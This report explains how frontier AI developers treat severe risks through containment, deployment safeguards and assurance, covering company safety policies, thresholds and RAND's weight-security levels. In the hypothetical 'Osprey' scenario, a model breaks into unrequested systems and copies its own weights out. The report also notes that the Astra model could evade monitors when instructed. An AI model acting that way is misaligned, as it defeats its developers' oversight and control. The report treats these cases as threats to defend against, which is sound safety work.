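# Containment, deployment safeguards and assurance processes in frontier AI risk treatment

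## What risk treatment means and where the three categories come from

Risk treatment is the stage of risk management in which an organisation chooses measures against a risk, puts them in place and checks that they work. For companies that build the most capable AI models, the relevant risks are severe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting on its own in ways its developer cannot stop. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) sorts the measures against such risks into three kinds. Containment controls who can access a model and what the model can access. Deployment safeguards limit harm from the model's use. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model with dangerous abilities will not cause severe harm. The framework came from SaferAI, a research group that borrows methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear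 power.

### Frontier developers and their safety policies

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near that level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a chat product or an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. This arrangement matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's filters or monitoring.

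A safety policy is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates Anthropic's first version to September 2023 in its index *Published company policies*. The index lists eight later versions, up to 3.4 in 2026, so any statement about what a company's policy contains needs a date.

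A summit in Seoul in May 2024 turned the practice of a few companies into an expectation for the industry. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and the British and South Korean governments announced them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and explain how the company would keep risks within those thresholds. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks within them. The commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its approach later if it publicly disclosed the change and its reasons.

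Compliance was partial. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published a policy and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had signed but not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither. IBM and Samsung, which had also signed, are harder to classify. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, while Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

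Several jurisdictions now have laws that deal with these frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the EU's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that deal with safety frameworks (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Companies still design their own risk management under the California law. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says the law relies on them to choose appropriate practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their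 claims. The content of the policies therefore matters more than it did when they were voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July, found that five developers had published fuller policies as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

### Treatment as one step of risk management

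Risk treatment was an established part of risk management before it was applied to AI. *A Comparative Review of Risk Management Standards* (Raz and Hillson, 2005) compared nine major standards by scope, process steps and emphasis. Campos and colleagues take from that review five steps that most industries share. An organisation first plans by setting out the context, allocating resources, deciding how much risk is acceptable and assigning responsibilities. It then identifies the risks and their sources. Next it analyses them, estimating how probable and how damaging each one is, and ranks them. In the treatment step, it decides what to do about each risk and does it. In the last step, control and monitoring, it watches both the risks and the measures for change.

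In the official vocabulary, risk treatment covers more than adding safeguards. *Risk treatment*, an entry from Serbia's national standards body, ISS, defines it as a "process to modify risk" and lists seven ways to do so. An organisation can avoid a risk by not starting or continuing the activity that creates it. It can remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood, change its consequences, or share it with another party through contracts or insurance. It can also keep the risk by informed decision, or take on more of it to pursue an opportunity. Most of these have a counterpart in AI. A developer that declines to train a model avoids the risk, and one that strips dangerous material out of the training data removes part of the source. A filter on the finished product makes harm less likely. A developer that releases the model knowing that the filter sometimes fails retains the remaining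 risk.

The risk that remains after treatment is called residual risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes the iterative process in the international standards: select the options, plan and carry them out, evaluate how well they work, decide whether the residual risk is acceptable and, if it is not, treat the risk again. Evaluation is needed because controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume, as noted in *Risk management* (2018), the general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. Treatment can also create new risks. For instance, a developer that stores customers' conversations to spot misuse must then protect those conversations.

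### The framework of February 2025

Campos and colleagues wrote their framework because, in their reading, the early company policies hardly drew on this literature. The policies had no well-defined limit on acceptable risk, little quantitative assessment and no systematic search for risks. The missing limit worried them most, because without one, risk can rise gradually as models improve and nobody can point to the moment it became too high. Their framework has four components.

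Risk identification covers both dangers that researchers have already described and unknown ones. A developer should set aside a known danger only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply. To find unknown dangers, the paper recommends open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model for faults without a fixed list of things to look for. Its example of such a danger comes from the growth in how much text a model can take in at once. A model that learned little about dangerous biology in training may still help with it if a user can paste in the relevant papers. Each serious risk then needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step scenario of how an ability could lead to real harm.

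Risk analysis and evaluation starts from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that must not be exceeded, ideally expressed as the probability of a specified harm per year. The developer translates this tolerance into thresholds on two kinds of indicators. Risk indicators measure how dangerous the model or its surroundings are, and control indicators measure how well the mitigations work. The developer pairs the thresholds so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection.

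In risk treatment, the developer builds that protection and keeps checking it. Risk governance, the fourth component, determines who makes the decisions and who verifies them. Each risk has an owner in senior management. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but does not make the risk decisions. The board oversees senior management, and auditors test whether the arrangement works.

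Campos and colleagues mostly follow the five traditional steps but make three changes. They include monitoring in treatment because they hold that both are needed to keep risk below the acceptable level. They move the choice of that level from planning to analysis because the natural unit differs between dangers (money for cyberattacks, lives for biological weapons). They also make governance a separate component because AI had little regulation and its practices were still new when they wrote.

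They also argue that most of the work belongs before the final training run. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a team that leaves its risk management until just before a release will be under commercial pressure to cut it short. Developers can use scaling laws, the observed relations between a model's size or computing power and its performance, to predict which thresholds a new model will cross. Once training starts, the two main tasks left are red teaming for surprises and capability evaluation, which means testing what the model can do while making a serious effort to draw out its full ability. A determined attacker will make the same effort, using better prompts and extra tools, so a half-hearted test would understate the danger.

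### The three kinds of mitigation

The paper defines containment measures as largely information security measures that control access to the model. It gives three examples from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. The first is extreme isolation of the storage that holds the weights. The second is strict application allow-listing, which lets a machine run only approved programs. The third is advanced insider threat programmes, which guard against the developer's own staff stealing the weights, whether by choice or under pressure. When the concern is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system, containment also includes confining a model that can act by itself.

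Deployment measures, or deployment safeguards, address risks that arise from the model's use. The main one is misuse, where a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm, but the definition also includes accidents. Examples from the British government's 2023 paper are filters on API inputs and outputs, safety fine-tuning (further training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests), and know-your-customer policies, under which the developer checks who a customer is.

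The case for assurance processes rests on a limit of capability testing. If a model fails every test of its ability to mount an attack, and the testers tried hard, the failure is decent evidence of safety. Once the model passes, the tests can only confirm that it could cause harm, and the developer needs other evidence that it will not. Campos and colleagues suggest two possible sources. Advanced interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, might reliably detect deception. Formal verification would prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. Neither was ready in early 2025, when Campos and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models. They asked developers for credible plans to develop such processes, with the underlying assumptions spelled out.

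### One model and three routes to harm

A hypothetical example shows what each category does. Suppose a developer trains a model called Osprey, and capability evaluations show that it can find an unknown flaw in a company's software and write a working attack on it. Real models have already found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to GovAI's report.

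If a criminal group stole Osprey's weights, it could run the model on its own machines without the developer's filters and customer checks, and it could weaken the model's trained refusals through further training. Deployment safeguards would do almost nothing to prevent this misuse. Containment has to prevent the theft, starting when the weights become worth stealing, which may be months before any customer sees the product.

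The same group could instead open an account. If Osprey will write the attack through the ordinary product, the group does not need the weights, and even perfect server security would make no difference. Deployment safeguards address this route. The customer check may turn the group away, the model may refuse, and a filter may catch a request disguised well enough to get past the refusal.

The remaining route to harm does not involve a criminal. The developer's own engineers give Osprey broad permissions to work on the company's code, and in pursuit of some goal it breaks into a system that nobody asked it to touch, or copies its own weights to an outside server. This could happen before release or even during training, whereas the dangers of aircraft mostly begin when they fly. Containment helps by restricting what Osprey can reach, but it is itself software, and Osprey is good at finding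 holes in software. If the developer cannot be confident that containment will hold, it needs grounds for believing that Osprey will not try to get past it, and an assurance process is meant to supply them.

Stelling and colleagues, who also wrote for SaferAI, restate the scheme roughly as follows: containment against theft or self-exfiltration (a model copying itself out), deployment measures against misuse, and assurance processes against loss of control. This version is easier to remember but slightly simpler than the original. It shows what each category mainly does, but not reliably where each measure belongs. Campos and colleagues tie assurance to a level of dangerous capability rather than to a single threat, include accidents under deployment, and place the confinement of an agent under containment even though it addresses loss of control.

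### An analysts' scheme

The three-part division comes mainly from people who study safety policies. The Seoul commitments give only two examples of mitigations, changes to how a system behaves and security controls for unreleased weights, which correspond roughly to deployment safeguards and containment. Company policies also tend to use two categories. Ziosi and colleagues compared five of them with international standards and found that they use the terms safety and security mitigations, or deployment and security safeguards. The third category, assurance processes, has a different origin. Campos and colleagues cite research on safety cases for the claim that capability evaluations eventually stop being enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A developer's policy usually has one passage on security and another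 on misuse, but readers may have to search for whatever the company has written about evidence that a dangerous model will behave safely.

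## How thresholds decide how much mitigation is needed

Each of the three kinds of mitigation can be made stronger, but stronger versions cost money, slow research and get in the way of legitimate customers, so a developer needs a rule for how much mitigation is enough. Campos and colleagues derive this rule from the risk tolerance.

### From a risk tolerance to paired thresholds

A complete risk tolerance specifies both a harm and a limit on its probability, as in "less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage". If the harm can't be quantified, Campos and colleagues accept a description of it, provided the probability is still a number. One of their examples allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

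Campos and colleagues would rather regulators set the risk tolerance than companies, because it represents how much risk society is willing to accept. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. AI had no comparable regulator when Campos and colleagues wrote, so they asked developers to set a tolerance themselves, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

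Developers can't measure a yearly probability of catastrophe by testing a model, so they have to translate the risk tolerance into something measurable. The main risk indicator is the model's capability, such as the share of a set of hacking tasks it completes. Other risk indicators track changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more or new software tools making an existing model more effective. For deployment safeguards, a control indicator could be how often testers jailbreak the model, which means getting around its refusals with a carefully written prompt. Containment is harder to measure on a continuous scale, so the paper allows security levels instead, based on how easily various kinds of attacker could steal the model. For assurance processes, it suggests the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a set standard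 of accuracy.

If a model reaches a danger threshold, the developer must meet the matching control threshold. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage under 1%.

The rule relates danger, protection and tolerated risk, and any two of them determine the third. The danger and the tolerated risk set the minimum level of protection. The danger and the level of protection determine how much risk remains, which a developer accepts if it goes ahead. The tolerated risk and the level of protection limit how capable the model may be. Campos and colleagues think developers are often in this last position, because few mitigations exist against the gravest risks. A company that cannot improve its protection can mainly adjust the model's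 capability.

The risk model links the three once experts have estimated a probability or a size for each step in its scenario. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. A set of such tasks would form a benchmark whose results, unlike those of ordinary benchmarks, have a known relation to real-world risk. The control threshold also simplifies the engineering, because a team can first decide how much protection the scenario requires and then choose between, say, a better filter and stricter customer checks.

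### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people try to misuse Osprey, the hypothetical hacking model from the previous section, 1,000 times a year. Each attempt has a 0.0002 chance (1 in 5,000) of ending in catastrophe if nothing hinders it. The developer tolerates at most a 1% chance of catastrophe per year.

Let q be the fraction of attempts that get past the deployment safeguards. About 1,000 × q attempts then go ahead each year. The chance that none of them ends in catastrophe is 0.9998 multiplied by itself 1,000 × q times, which is very close to exp(−0.2q). The yearly risk is therefore:

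risk ≈ 1 − exp(−0.2q)

Without safeguards, every attempt gets through (q = 1) and the risk is about 18%. To reduce the risk to 1%, the developer must keep q below about 5%, which means stopping at least 19 out of 20 attempts.

This calculation assumes that the weights stay on the developer's servers. Now add a 2% chance per year that someone steals them, after which all 1,000 attempts go unhindered:

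risk ≈ 0.02 × 18% + 0.98 × (1 − exp(−0.2q))

The first term comes to about 0.36%, so the risk from theft takes up more than a third of the 1% tolerance before counting misuse of the product. To keep the total within 1%, q must fall to about 3.3%. A more capable model also requires a lower q. If the chance of catastrophe per attempt doubles, q must stay under about 2.5% even without theft.

| Chance of catastrophe per unhindered attempt | Yearly chance of theft | Largest acceptable q |
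|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | None | 5.0% |
| 0.0002 | 2% | 3.3% |
| 0.0004 | None | 2.5% |
| 0.0004 | 2% | 0.9% |

The containment threshold and the deployment threshold therefore depend on each other. A team that sets q at 5% without considering server security has set it too high. The developer can trade one kind of protection for the other within limits. If the security team halves the chance of theft to 1%, q can rise again to just over 4%. If the chance of theft reaches about 5.5%, theft alone uses up the whole tolerance, and even a perfect filter could not bring Osprey within it. The last row of the table also shows that the two pressures compound. When theft is counted, a model twice as dangerous needs safeguards that let through less than a third as much.

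Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. If Osprey can also help with biological weapons and the developer reserves half of the 1% for that danger, the limit on q for hacking falls to 2.5% even without theft.

The arithmetic treats attempts as independent, but attackers learn from one another. Suppose the safeguards normally hold q at 5%, but someone publishes a jailbreak that works every time and the developer needs a month to fix it. If attempts come evenly through the year, that month lifts the yearly risk above 2.5%. An average success rate measured before release can fail to reflect this risk at all.

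### Thresholds in published policies

Company policies usually describe the harm and the danger thresholds but leave out the probability of the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers severe harms that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company wrote for its own use, sets a much higher bar of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both documents are in use, and OpenAI says they may define catastrophic risk differently because they serve different purposes. Under the newer framework, OpenAI keeps risks within "acceptable levels" but attaches no probability to them, so its published risk tolerance covers only the severity of harm.

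The newer framework sets three danger tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it removes existing bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the third if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. The second weapons tier covers meaningfully helping a novice make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fourth risk category, harmful manipulation, has no worked-out tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to contribute more than testing before it.

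Most of these tiers have no published numerical cut-off. OpenAI sets performance levels on its tests in advance, as signs that a model may have reached a new tier, but it makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the threshold as crossed as a precaution.

Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research do include numbers. OpenAI's framework sets its top threshold for self-improvement at a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include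 automation. Such numbers help only if people agree on what they measure. Anthropic revised its definition in both April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The required controls are defined even more loosely. For a model at its "High" level in biology, OpenAI requires security controls and misuse safeguards of a matching standard. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Anthropic used to list specific controls for each future capability level, but it found such lists too rigid and now recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. It concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

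| Source | Severe harm | Limit on probability | A danger threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues (fictional example) | $500 million in damage | 1% per year | 60% on Cybench | Security level 3 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | "Acceptable levels" | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Safeguards in proportion to the risk |
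| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Much the same wording | Security and misuse safeguards of "High" standard |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | For example, existential threats | "Reliably low" | Significantly helps people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep current protections or better |

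### Stopping when the controls are not ready

An if-then rule needs a consequence for developers that cannot meet it. Campos and colleagues say such developers must pause development until their controls reach the required level.

OpenAI's framework has a graded version of this rule. At the High level, OpenAI will not deploy a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, it had defined the Critical danger threshold but had not yet specified any of these safeguards or controls.

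OpenAI applied the rule in August 2026, when it announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and stated that OpenAI considered its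 safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days later.

This is good evidence that a safety policy can slow a company down at real cost. It is weaker evidence for the rule as written, because the two-week pause came after AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the break-in might have led to a pause under any policy. OpenAI also continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, so development slowed but did not stop.

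The control threshold is the weakest point. OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while it was already building one, and then decided for itself that it had met the requirement. It published control indicators, including that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But it gave no minimum for this figure. The remaining 8.5% does not correspond to q in the worked example, because filters and monitoring come after the refusal, and a test set is not a sample of real attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to.

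Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction six months earlier. Until February 2026, it described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February, dropped that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the change left existing protections in place but weakened Anthropic's promises about future models. For instance, security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves went from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry.

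Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its main reason, since the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, report a further reason. Because a crossed threshold could trigger very expensive measures or even a pause, the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. In terms of the three-way relation, Anthropic had fixed the tolerance and doubted that it could reach the protection that future models would need, so it would have had to stop increasing capability. Instead, it gave up the fixed tolerance, at least as a unilateral commitment.

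Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a published report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. A pause would have been a believable signal of danger because it is costly, and it might have helped solve the collective action problem Anthropic describes. They add that people who had taken the promise as binding lost trust, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

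Even so, they came to hold a mildly favourable view. They had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy already contained an escape clause. They think Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later invoke the clause, or drop it openly and explain why, and they prefer the last option. Their case depends on their prediction that Anthropic would not have paused, which outsiders cannot check.

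The collective action argument is also a forecast, since Anthropic says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Over the summer, OpenAI held back training for several weeks and still released a frontier model soon afterwards. That is little evidence about a pause that would have to last until a company could keep out the best-resourced attackers in the world, the case where Anthropic's argument is strongest. Anthropic's current policy still allows a pause, and the company says it would "strongly consider" one to make its models safer, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a stated condition for pausing.

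### Measuring risk against competitors

Clauses about competitors predate the 2026 rewrite. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent mitigations.

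OpenAI has a similar clause. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

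Anthropic now starts from a lower baseline and commits to do more in certain situations, two of which concern models that can automate AI research on a large scale. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, again delaying if necessary. Separately, if a single competitor adopts a much better mitigation that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay anything. Neither commitment to delay covers the situation that seems most likely in a close race, where several companies are near the front and some of them are careless.

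If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and defends a release partly on the ground that its own models add little to that risk, it commits to publishing how it compares with competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

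These clauses replace an absolute tolerance with a limit on how much risk one company adds. In the invented example, suppose a rival releases a model as capable as Osprey, with safeguards that let half of all attempts through. Misusers will choose the rival's model because it is easier to misuse, and the yearly risk from 1,000 attempts will rise to about 9.5%. Osprey's developer can then argue, correctly, that relaxing its own q from 5% to 40% would change little, since nobody who wants to cause harm needs Osprey, and that its safeguards would still be stricter than the rival's. But the rival can reason the same way when it builds its next model, and neither company has a reason to return to 5%. Public acknowledgement makes this weakening of safeguards visible, which has some value, but does not reverse it.

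Even if every company stays within an absolute risk tolerance, their combined risk can exceed it. If ten developers each have a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10% a year. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, and no single company can enforce a limit on the total.

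Both problems suggest the need for a limit that all developers share. Anthropic likewise writes that third parties with authority over every relevant developer would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want AI developers to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would set an if-then rule for the whole industry.

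### The dispute over numbers

Campos and colleagues largely accept the objection that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities. They call the Cybench figures fictional and say that linking capabilities to risks quantitatively remains challenging with current methods. Anthropic had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 2024 it dropped a fixed safety buffer between its models and its capability thresholds because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to know how large the buffer should be.

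In the worked example, a developer can estimate the number of attempts from its usage logs and hire testers to estimate q, but it cannot learn the chance of catastrophe per attempt by counting catastrophes that have not happened. It would also be slow to discover from experience that its guess was wrong. Even if the true yearly risk were 5%, five times the tolerance, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years in a row without a catastrophe. If the guess of 0.0002 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, keeping q at 5% means a yearly risk of anywhere between 0.1% and 9.5%.

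Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of rare disasters, and they build up their estimates from parts. Event trees follow the consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do something similar. The method should help, though probably less than it does for reactors, because AI safeguards face attackers who study them.

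The better reply is that a developer has a tolerance whether or not it writes one down. On the invented figures, a company that releases Osprey with q at 10% has accepted a yearly risk of about 2%. Campos and colleagues say that developers without a stated tolerance define one through their choice of mitigations, in a form that most outsiders cannot understand. The objection also confuses choosing a limit with showing that a model is within it. Choosing a limit is a value judgement and needs no forecast. A company could publish a limit of 1% a year now, and people who thought it too high could dispute it.

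Showing compliance does need the forecast, so the objection still largely applies here. A precise figure built on weak guesses can reassure people who ought to worry. If a pause depends on the figure, everyone involved has a reason to find 0.9% rather than 1.1%. Anthropic faced the same pressure under the old thresholds.

Rough numbers are more useful for comparisons than for absolute levels. As long as the overall risk is small, doubling the danger per attempt halves the acceptable q, whatever the true danger is. If the yearly chance of theft is 2% and q is also 2%, theft and misuse of the product contribute about equally to the risk. A developer that has already reduced q to 0.5% would therefore do better to spend its next dollar on guarding the weights than on another filter, and it can work this out without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

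## Containment: protecting the model and confining it

Containment has to stop people from copying the model's weights. It also has to keep a model that can act by itself inside the systems its developer assigned to it. Several measures do both.

### Why theft undoes the other safeguards

As the Osprey example showed, most deployment safeguards work only while requests pass through the developer's servers, and a thief can remove the trained refusals that travel with the weights. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that the thief could also pass the unrestricted version on to many others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights with weights a company releases on purpose, but notes that thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a company does.

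Stealing a model also avoids almost the whole cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues published by the American research institute RAND in 2024, gives the figures. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that rate, a thief could produce 750 million words for under $5,000. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure of its network, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

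Model weights are easier to guard than most of an AI company's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time, whereas an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Most people who use a model also never need to read its weights directly.

### The protective layers

Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key. A developer encrypts the weights in storage and whenever they move between machines, and keeps the keys in a separate system. The weights are still exposed while the model runs, because the chips have to work with decrypted numbers. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues,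 2026) notes, among other gaps, that commercial confidential computing products do not aim to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

The next layer limits who can reach the weights. A developer can require several people to approve any sensitive action, log every access, and give researchers an interface that lets them run the model but makes it hard to copy. OpenAI lists multi-party approval, detailed logs and rate limits among its protections. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces make this disagreement less important, because researchers who can run their experiments through an interface don't need direct access to the weights.

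Isolated storage means keeping the weights on a few dedicated machines with little or no connection to anything else. An extra copy on a less secure server would undermine this protection. The developer can also use hardware to limit how fast data leaves the machines. Copying two terabytes of weights takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, which gives the security team a chance to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

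Allow-lists of approved software can be very strict. In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, staff must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs on machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights.

All of these measures are weaker against people who have a legitimate reason to be near the weights. An insider-threat programme includes vetting these people, training their colleagues to report concerns and monitoring for unusual activity. Thiergart and colleagues propose dividing staff into five tiers, with stricter background checks for those with wider access, and requiring two people to be present in the most sensitive areas. They leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents without a government's help.

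A developer's security also depends on its suppliers and contractors. RAND wants companies to monitor and secure the full supply chain, including the air conditioners. Thiergart and colleagues extend this to training data, which an attacker could plant to corrupt the model, but they concede that nobody can yet detect such material reliably. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model* relays an outside group's claim that it had gained access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. The group may have come in through a contractor's systems. Using a model without permission is much less serious than holding its weights, but a company's own defences do little to prevent access through systems that another company secures.

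Outside audits check whether the other layers work. OpenAI cites a standard security audit and certification, along with red teaming and penetration testing, in which people attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. RAND's requirements become stricter as the expected attacker becomes stronger. Ordinary external reviews are enough against the weakest attackers. Stronger attackers call for an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code, and still stronger ones call for testers with experience of intelligence agencies.

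Strength in one layer does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker can pick the easiest method. For example, a fully patched server offers little protection if its administrator has taken a bribe. RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine categories, ranging from software flaws to bribery.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team wanted companies and governments to be able to say how much security a model needs without listing every control. After interviewing more than 30 experts, the team sorted hacking operations into five categories by their resources and skill. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for each category. In general, a defence against an attack first appears at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the attacks were probably out of reach for the three weaker categories but feasible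 for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, managed keys, external reviews |
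| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, multi-party approval, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, strict allow-lists, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, trusted suppliers only, eight independent layers |

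The same government can fall under SL4 or SL5, depending on how much it wants the model. Leading states can run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve their full effort for a handful of targets. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attack as comparable to the work of 1,000 specialists over years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

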